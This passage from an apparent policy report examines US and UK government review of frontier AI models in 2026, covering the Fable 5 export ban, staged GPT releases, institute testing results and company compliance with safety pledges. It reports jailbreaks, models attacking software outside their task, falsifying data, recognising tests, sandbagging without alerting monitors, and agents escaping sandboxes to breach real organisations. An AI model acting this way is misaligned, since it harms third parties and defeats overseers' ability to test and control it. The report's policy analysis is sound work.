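By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks risky ones. The company says it stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these then go to a less capable model. Anthropic gives no figure for these false alarms, so outsiders cannot weigh the disruption to users against the gain in safety. CAISI testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic,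 agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because that assessment included the old safeguards, an emergency ban is hard to explain unless other agencies disagreed with CAISI.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out these terms in a letter that also covers collaboration on future releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*.

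Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer and includes earlier government access to models and their safeguards, company staff to work alongside the evaluators, computing power for government tests, and advance copies of reports on threats. Some of this continues nearly two years of previous work, so it is unclear how much the government gained from the ban. Still, the dispute over one jailbreak ended with commitments that cover models Anthropic had not yet built.

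### GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Axios calls this request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

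OpenAI had an understanding with those two offices, but after it shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials, Lutnick warned it not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. Under a written approval regime, a developer would at least know whose consent it needed.

The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government", whereas *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent names and the government gave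 feedback. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company that needs officials' goodwill will probably treat their feedback as a decision. According to CNA, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he did not like the government "picking the customers".

CAISI carried out further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

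The government may not have caused all 13 days of delay. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by people before the wider launch, so at least some of the wait was useful to the company. But OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from users and cyber defenders, and it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

What the review changed is even less clear. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not detail them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Quartz (2026) adds only that federal reviewers flagged concerns for the company to resolve. The model did launch with stricter safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the most powerful version, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful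 activity as those on earlier models. The government review cannot be the only reason, because OpenAI had already announced stronger safeguards when the preview began, and private red-teamers had been testing them since 3 June.

The system card also reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours. Its testers had inside information that a real attacker would lack, and OpenAI worked to block the techniques they reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The US government's decisions on the two models are hard to reconcile. It banned Fable over what its developer calls a narrow jailbreak, but dropped its request for limits on OpenAI's model although broader jailbreaks probably remained. There may be a sound reason, such as a difference in what the two models can do once someone gets past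 the safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell without published criteria.

### GPT-6 Astra

Altman predicted in July that the process would be "much smoother" for OpenAI's next model. By the time Astra was ready, the agencies had finished their framework, and OpenAI submitted the model for review. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) describes Astra as the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI says this level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

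OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a staged release. A limited set of organisations received the model from 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow in the following days. The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Because OpenAI restricts the most dangerous abilities separately, it can release the model to most customers before it can trust all of them with those abilities.

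GPT-5.6, which OpenAI rated below the critical level, spent 13 days in limited preview, whereas the company planned to release Astra to the public within days of giving it to the first users. The interval may be shorter because the process improved, as Altman expected. Reviewers may also have had more time before the first stage of release. The framework allows them up to 30 days, so they could have received Astra in early August. Or the review may have been less demanding.

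The framework is unpublished, so the public record does not show which of these is right. CBS News points out that outsiders do not know whether companies disclose new breakthroughs in the reviews. OpenAI's own policy called for stronger safeguards at the critical level anyway, so the review may not have caused the restrictions on Astra.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said it did so because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably limit itself to what its users had authorised. OpenAI made this decision without a government order, even though it delayed a product the company could have sold.

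The case is better evidence that companies will hold back models that exceed their instructions than that they will hold back models that help criminals. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold its model back, because a model that exceeds its instructions can harm the customer who bought it. Criminal use mostly harms people who aren't customers, and Shavell's work on liability suggests that a company has less reason to prevent that kind of harm, especially if victims cannot trace it.

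OpenAI also made the decision under official scrutiny. The FTC was already investigating AI companies, and OpenAI signed the White House accord the day after the press reported that it had shelved the model. This scrutiny may have made a failed launch look more damaging, though it did not amount to an order. Cancelling a public release does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally, where a system that exceeds its authority could still do harm.

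### Whether cooperation resolved the Fable dispute

Officials described the Fable dispute as a problem the two sides solved together. David Sacks, whom InfoQ (2026) identifies as a White House AI adviser, wrote during the ban that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the weakness and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible". Lutnick later said his department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, and Anthropic called the resolution constructive.

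The events give this reading some support. An outside company found a weakness, the developer built a safeguard against it, government testers checked the result, and the model was available again within three weeks. A statutory process with hearings and appeals could easily have taken longer. The government also lifted its sanction once the company had complied, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

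But it started near the top of their enforcement pyramid. Officials could have sent Anthropic the report from Amazon and asked for a fix by a set date, but Anthropic's account mentions no such request before the order. The talks took place while the company could not sell its best models. A developer in that position will accept terms it might otherwise refuse, so a quick settlement is weak evidence that the concern was serious or the terms reasonable. Earlier cooperation had also failed, since the government took part in testing before the launch and the weakness came to light only afterwards.

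Critics therefore see the case as de facto licensing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" regime with no consistent rules. This criticism fits the period after 12 June, when Anthropic needed official permission to serve foreign nationals and the government decided which customers could return first. It fits the launch less well, because Anthropic released Fable 5 without anyone's consent, which an approval regime would have made unlawful.

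The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government had no set criteria or threshold for acting, no duty to publish its reasons and no appeal process. These objections fit the record better than its conclusion that a company cannot turn to the courts. That conclusion probably goes too far, because a lack of published reasons makes a lawsuit harder but not impossible.

Deciding without criteria risks uneven treatment, and there are signs of it beyond the contrast with GPT-5.6. While Fable was offline, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which rivals Mythos in cyber capability, and met much less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI presented the update as part of its work with security companies and researchers, whereas Fable was open to the general public.

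Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. As a first step, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure four things:

- how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
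- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. Officials might score it differently, but both sides would then be arguing about the same question. The companies drafting the scale have an interest in how officials would use it, which is a reason for the government to decide for itself what score justifies a ban.

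Licensing explains more of what happened than cooperation does. A government order took the models off the market, and official approval brought them back. The two sides did cooperate in negotiating the terms of that approval, and their talks produced the new safeguard.

### When a voluntary request is hard to refuse

OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 preview as voluntary, and legally it was. But the company agreed to it two weeks after Anthropic, a leading rival, lost its best models overnight. In the enforcement pyramid, a company's decision depends on how likely it thinks escalation is, and Anthropic's experience must have raised OpenAI's estimate.

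Some evidence also suggests that fear was not the main reason. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew Fable. In its announcement, OpenAI justified a phased release partly by uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools. Pressure may therefore have had less influence on the decision to hold a preview than on its length and the choice of customers.

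An official has since made the threat more explicit. According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", and that it had many other tools. Cato reports the remark second-hand and opposes the policy, so Michael's full statement may have been more qualified. As reported, the sanction depends on a company's conduct toward the government, regardless of how dangerous its model is, so a developer with a safe model could face controls for declining a review that the June order calls voluntary.

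Supporters of the policy could reply that voluntary schemes work better when backed by a credible sanction, as enforceable pledges do in the models of racing companies. But in those models, only companies that break a pledge face penalties. Going by Michael's reported remark, companies that never made a pledge would face them too. No developer in the four cases openly refused a request and released its model anyway, so it is still unknown how far the government would go.

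## What government testing has found and missed

Government testers missed the weakness that later led to Claude Fable 5's removal from the market. It is hard to tell how typical this failure was, because the two main institutes differ greatly in how much they publish.

### What the two institutes publish

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a slide presentation from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the terms of CAISI's agreements with developers. CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after release, and in return it shares its results confidentially with developers so that they can improve their safeguards.

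CAISI's recently published model evaluations tend to cover Chinese systems. NIST lists an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, and in July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. Outsiders can download and test many Chinese models but not unreleased American ones, so secrecy about the American models deprives them of more information.

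Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published flaw helps attackers until the developer fixes it, but the secrecy need not be permanent. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint evaluations of two models they had tested before release under voluntary arrangements, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI has continued to publish, with reports in 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from Britain or from system cards, in which developers decide how much of an outside tester's work to include.

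### Safeguards that hold for hours

In December 2025 the British science ministry (DSIT) summarised two years of UK AISI's work in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Testers had found some way around the safeguards of every system they examined. However, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. This measure is useful because it gives some idea of how much effort an attack would take. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from government testing, since developers had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

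Later results suggest no further gain of that size. Digital Today reports that in spring 2026 UK AISI's testers took about six hours to find a method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious prompt they had prepared. Testers also often got past GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards within hours. But testers improve with practice, so safeguards could be getting stronger even if the time needed to get past them stays the same.

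OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new ones, which the company then worked to block. The private testers could see which layer of the safeguards had stopped them, but OpenAI's red-teamers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Better access may well explain the difference. If so, government testers with access only to the finished product could miss jailbreaks that the developer's own staff know about.

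### A test that was meant to last

UK AISI also measures what models can do with their safeguards switched off. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, slightly more than Mythos Preview, and completed a 32-step simulated intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The institute then spent five months building a harder simulation called Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every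 time.

The conditions favoured the models. No human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error let the models start further inside it than UK AISI had intended. The simulated company was also much smaller and simpler than most real ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). However, UK AISI thinks the models could have done better with a larger budget or a human guide. The test is a poor forecast of real attacks but better evidence of how fast the models are improving.

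UK AISI published the result on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released version had stricter safeguards. Officials and the company may therefore have known the result before the launch, but customers and organisations that might have to defend themselves did not.

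### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra's release, UK AISI also tested whether the model would stay within the limits of its task. The institute based the test on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source software. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the environment, so no live system was at risk. The testers switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

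GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs, or about 12 per cent. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card on 3 September, which may explain the difference. The institute published the higher figure on 28 September, more than three weeks after the first customers received the model. In the system card, the count fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. This safeguard is fragile, however, because it depends on every user writing clear instructions.

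OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. In one, OpenAI planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra was the better aligned model, but cautioned that a rate of zero in one test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

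Both sets of results can be correct, because the testers put the models in different situations. OpenAI had designed its planted-target test in response to an incident with its earlier models, while UK AISI drew on cases involving other targets. UK AISI had its own ideas about what might go wrong, and it found a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. This is the best published evidence for outside review, and that review was voluntary.

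The main doubt about the finding is whether Astra had detected that it was in a simulation. Its written reasoning often raised the possibility and sometimes identified real inaccuracies in the set-up. If the model attacks only when it has correctly detected that nothing real is at stake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave outside a simulation. But UK AISI points out that other companies' models have described parts of a real environment as simulated and then exceeded their limits.

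### Whether developers fixed what testers found

The table compares four of UK AISI's findings with the known response.

| Model | Finding | Known response | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A way past the safeguards after about six hours | Public version has safeguards | Whether the method still worked after release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Universal jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI worked to block the reported techniques | How many similar techniques remained |
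| GPT-6 Astra | Unrequested attacks in simulation | Release with classifiers on and new monitoring of the model's actions | Whether the underlying tendency changed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Success in every Zero Energy run | Stricter safeguards at launch, according to OpenAI | How well those safeguards resist attack |

Outsiders cannot confirm in any of these cases that the developer removed the problem before release. OpenAI acted on specific reports about GPT-5.6, so testing probably stopped some attacks. It presents the monitoring for Astra as a general precaution, so the link between the British finding and that safeguard is uncertain. OpenAI also acknowledges that the monitor can miss misbehaviour or intervene too late. The Zero Energy case involves a capability rather than a defect, so the developer cannot patch it and can only restrict who may use it or hold the model back.

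### Short windows and models that recognise tests

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra privately. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test with only 100 runs would have missed this behaviour about 84 per cent of the time (0.9983¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84). Public accounts of government tests tend to give the hours an attack took but not the days testers had the model, so outsiders can seldom tell how much rare behaviour those testers could have missed.

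Models that recognise tests would remain a problem even if testers had more time. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, Apollo found explicit signs of test awareness in 50.6 per cent of samples. It concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing window, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. UK AISI has had a similar problem. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name.

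A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI's researchers instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without alerting the monitors meant to detect this. The experiment shows that Astra is able to do this, but not that it does so unprompted. Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is, and UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A negative result also depends on how much time and computing power the testers give the model. Two tests of Astra illustrate this, though they were not identical. Irregular, a private security laboratory, saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's staff let the model work on a widely used browser for 29 hours and then for another 12, with up to 64 helper agents, and it succeeded against the official version.

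Finally, the version that testers examine may not be the one released to the public. If the developer tightens its safeguards after the test, the results will make the released model look less safe than it is. A late change can also introduce a weakness that no outsider has looked for. Either an agreement or a law could give testers a right to examine the final version, but the developer would then have to stop changing the model long enough for them to test it.

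### Harm before a launch review

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, reported that autonomous agents had breached its systems. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents were its own. They had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests. Later in July, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during the company's own tests. This happened because a misconfigured outside testing environment had a live internet connection. In September the Australian prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had entered the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

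UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise in which the institute tested seven models. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed it on 28 July through general network monitoring. Staff contained it within about an hour and have found no resulting harm, which they attribute partly to the vigilance of people outside the institute.

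UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as was common in such tests. OpenAI reports that the agents' instructions named the systems they could attack but did not explain what they could use the internet for. The institute says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. It now plans to justify internet access case by case and to monitor evaluations as they run.

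A review tied to public launch would have done little about this. By late July, Anthropic and OpenAI had released Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards that the testers then switched off. A launch review examines the version that customers will use, but the danger here came from a less restricted version that only specialists could run. The June order's 30-day window and the Senate bills' 21 or 45 days of compulsory access also come too late, because developers may have run a model internally for months by then.

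The rules closest to the problem apply to internal use. California's quarterly risk summaries could alert officials, though possibly long after the event, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict internal use in an emergency. Neither sets a standard for containing an agent during a test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring that can summon staff to stop a run, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. Governments could seek similar precautions by agreement or require them by law. The advantage of a law is that it would cover companies that have not yet had an incident to learn from.

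### Budgets, leadership and independence

CAISSI, the American centre, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April the government hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

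One measured part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 graphics-processor hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, or 4 per cent of CAISSI's annual budget. Other tests cost much less to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run cost $168, although specialists had needed five months to build the simulation. Developers can lend the government computing power, as Anthropic has promised to do, but any experts they lent would not be independent.

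CAISSI's budget understates the United States' capacity for testing. In May NIST described the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing, but the June order assigned the classified cyber benchmark to the security agencies. The NSA may have ample staff for that work, though the work is secret. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISSI's shortages matter most for biological and chemical risks and for models that act beyond their instructions.

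Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The former officials did not describe any case of a changed result, but outsiders would have trouble detecting one while publication is halted.

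### What a mandate would add

A legal duty to allow testing would give testers access to models from companies that do not currently participate. It could also set the terms of that access, for example by requiring companies to provide the model weights or the final safeguards. It might add only a modest number of models, because the leading American developers already work with CAISI.

Suppose a testing agency has 600 staff-weeks a year (the figures here are invented). It can spend 60 staff-weeks on each model if ten developers volunteer one model each, but only 20 if a law brings in 30 models and no new staff. If the law set a fixed deadline, the tests would become shallower, and if it required approval before release, the models would have to wait. The agency could reduce these problems by concentrating on the most dangerous models, if the law let it choose. More models would also mean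 more risky tests to contain, and UK AISI's incident shows that even a well-funded tester can fail to contain them.

A statute could also give the American centre the resources and protections it lacks: a stable budget, a director the White House could not easily dismiss, and a deadline for publishing results. But Congress could grant all of these while leaving developers free to decline testing. UK AISI also relies on voluntary access, yet it has more money and publishes far more, so the American centre's limited publication is not an inevitable result of cooperative review. Dependence on developers' goodwill might still affect which findings UK AISI publishes or how it words them, and we cannot tell from its public record.

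Another option is to make developers pay for private evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act would. Companies can now limit those evaluators' access or stop using them, the Associated Press notes, but a law could prevent this. The government would need fewer testers of its own, but it would still need people who can recognise a weak evaluation. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, told the agency that there is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Until there is, officials overseeing private evaluators would have to judge each method's quality themselves, which takes much the same expertise as running the tests.

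## Whether companies keep voluntary and legal commitments

Government testers depend on developers to provide the agreed version of a model, act on the findings and report later problems. A developer can fail to do any of this, whether it is promised or legally required. Researchers have scored companies' voluntary promises in some detail. The legal duties are newer, and the public record on them is mainly one disputed release, one serious incident that California's law did not require anyone to report, and a first round of questions from the European Commission.

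### The White House promises of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

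The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13 per cent. Scores varied even more across individual promises.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
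| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, and 11 companies scored zero on it. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results, but only 17 per cent is consistent with the company scores it reports. The next-lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

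Two of the promises that companies kept least are the closest to pre-release review. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving government testers access to their models, and only they had red-teamed for every risk on the list. Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed to government testing in May 2026, almost three years after the original promise and under a different president, so the promise probably had little influence on their decision.

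A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. Some high scores are also weak evidence that a company kept its commitments. The average for watermarking was 92 per cent, partly because companies with no audio or image models got the points automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

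Vague wording made the promises harder to score. The two raters initially agreed on 76 per cent of the scores; they would have agreed on about half if they had scored at random at the same average rate.

The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The study included only companies that had signed, so it cannot show how much the commitments changed their behaviour.

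### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. This promise is easier to check, at least if any published framework counts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that 12 of the 20 signatories, or 60 per cent, had published frameworks by December 2025. Eleven of them were already on METR's early-2025 list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, although xAI's entry was a draft. Only Nvidia was added between the two counts, so most companies that missed the deadline had still not published a framework months later.

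The compliance rate is much lower if an incomplete framework counts as a broken promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 companies had failed to keep at least one part of the promise. These included Meta and xAI, though both appear on METR's list.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June and graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute publishes only the average grades, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

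The index covers some promises, including the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, but also matters on which a company may have promised nothing, such as military use, so its grades reflect safety practice more broadly than compliance alone. The institute's mission is to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and some reviewers lead groups that campaign on AI safety, so a panel with other priorities might grade differently. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented the previous edition, which covered eight companies.

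| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey have the four lowest scores. They may have weaker safety practices, but the reviewers also had less information about them.

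No company earned more than a B- for its safety framework. The institute reports that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who has the authority to decide. It found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a risk threshold to a decision about deployment, so even perfect compliance with a framework like xAI's would be weak evidence of safety.

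### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this central promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and that the change was meant to avoid slowing development.

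The condition reflects the argument that if one company stops alone, its rivals may build an equally dangerous model with less care. Anthropic has since endorsed the option of a pause, but according to the Future of Life Institute, only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop together on terms each can verify. The race models described earlier would predict this reluctance to stop alone, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. If a promise lapses when rivals are close, it gives the least protection when companies are under the most pressure to take risks.

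The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the index that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have set up a durable alternative.

A company that drops a pledge may still hold back a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, after the institute had listed OpenAI among the companies retreating from their pledges. But outsiders can no longer hold the company to the pledge it dropped. Ordinary compliance scores may not reflect this loss, because a company that replaces a strict promise with a lenient one can comply fully with its policy both before and after the change.

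California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change. Anthropic had endorsed the law in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), partly because the law leaves developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. The law requires developers to follow their frameworks but lets them revise them, so it can hold a company to its current commitments without preventing the company from weakening them later.

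### California's first year

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI became the first company publicly accused of breaking it. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as "high" risk in cybersecurity. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by any model at that level. OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

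OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and that the company's tests and internal experts had found no such ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

In the model's system card, OpenAI says that it also lacked definitive evidence of "high" cyber capability, but activated the associated safeguards anyway. It did not add the disputed safeguards despite its uncertainty about the model's autonomy.

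The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute shows that SB 53 can give a watchdog's complaint legal weight, but that much depends on a text the company itself writes and interprets. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

The reporting duty did not cover a more serious event in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to tell the state because the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had contacted law enforcement and other authorities.

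KQED adds that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures at that point, which does not mean that other developers had none.

In August OpenAI called for the law to go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Fortune (2026) cites an expert who thought stricter rules might also help the company keep its lead over competitors. A company's support for a law is weak evidence that it will comply with it.

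Outsiders can read the frameworks and model reports that SB 53 requires, but not much of what companies send to the state. Developers submit incident reports and summaries of internal risks confidentially, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency office, Cal OES. CalMatters (2025) notes that nobody can obtain the incident reports through public records requests, and that the versions for legislators and the governor may be redacted. There are good security reasons for some of this secrecy, but it prevents researchers from calculating a compliance rate.

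ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wants a stricter federal standard, but events so far fit its description. A watchdog raised concerns about GPT-5.3-Codex, and Hugging Face was the first to reveal the attack against it.

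In November 2026 Singer and colleagues published a guide to carrying out the law, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They write that California has yet to decide, among other things, which companies such policies should cover and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Until the state settles questions like these, researchers have no firm standard for scoring compliance. After working on the guide, one of its writers moved to Anthropic, an adviser moved to OpenAI, and another writer joined the state office that receives the reports. Such moves could bring expertise to the state, but they also make it harder to find assessors with no ties to the companies or the state.

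### The EU's code and the first requests for information

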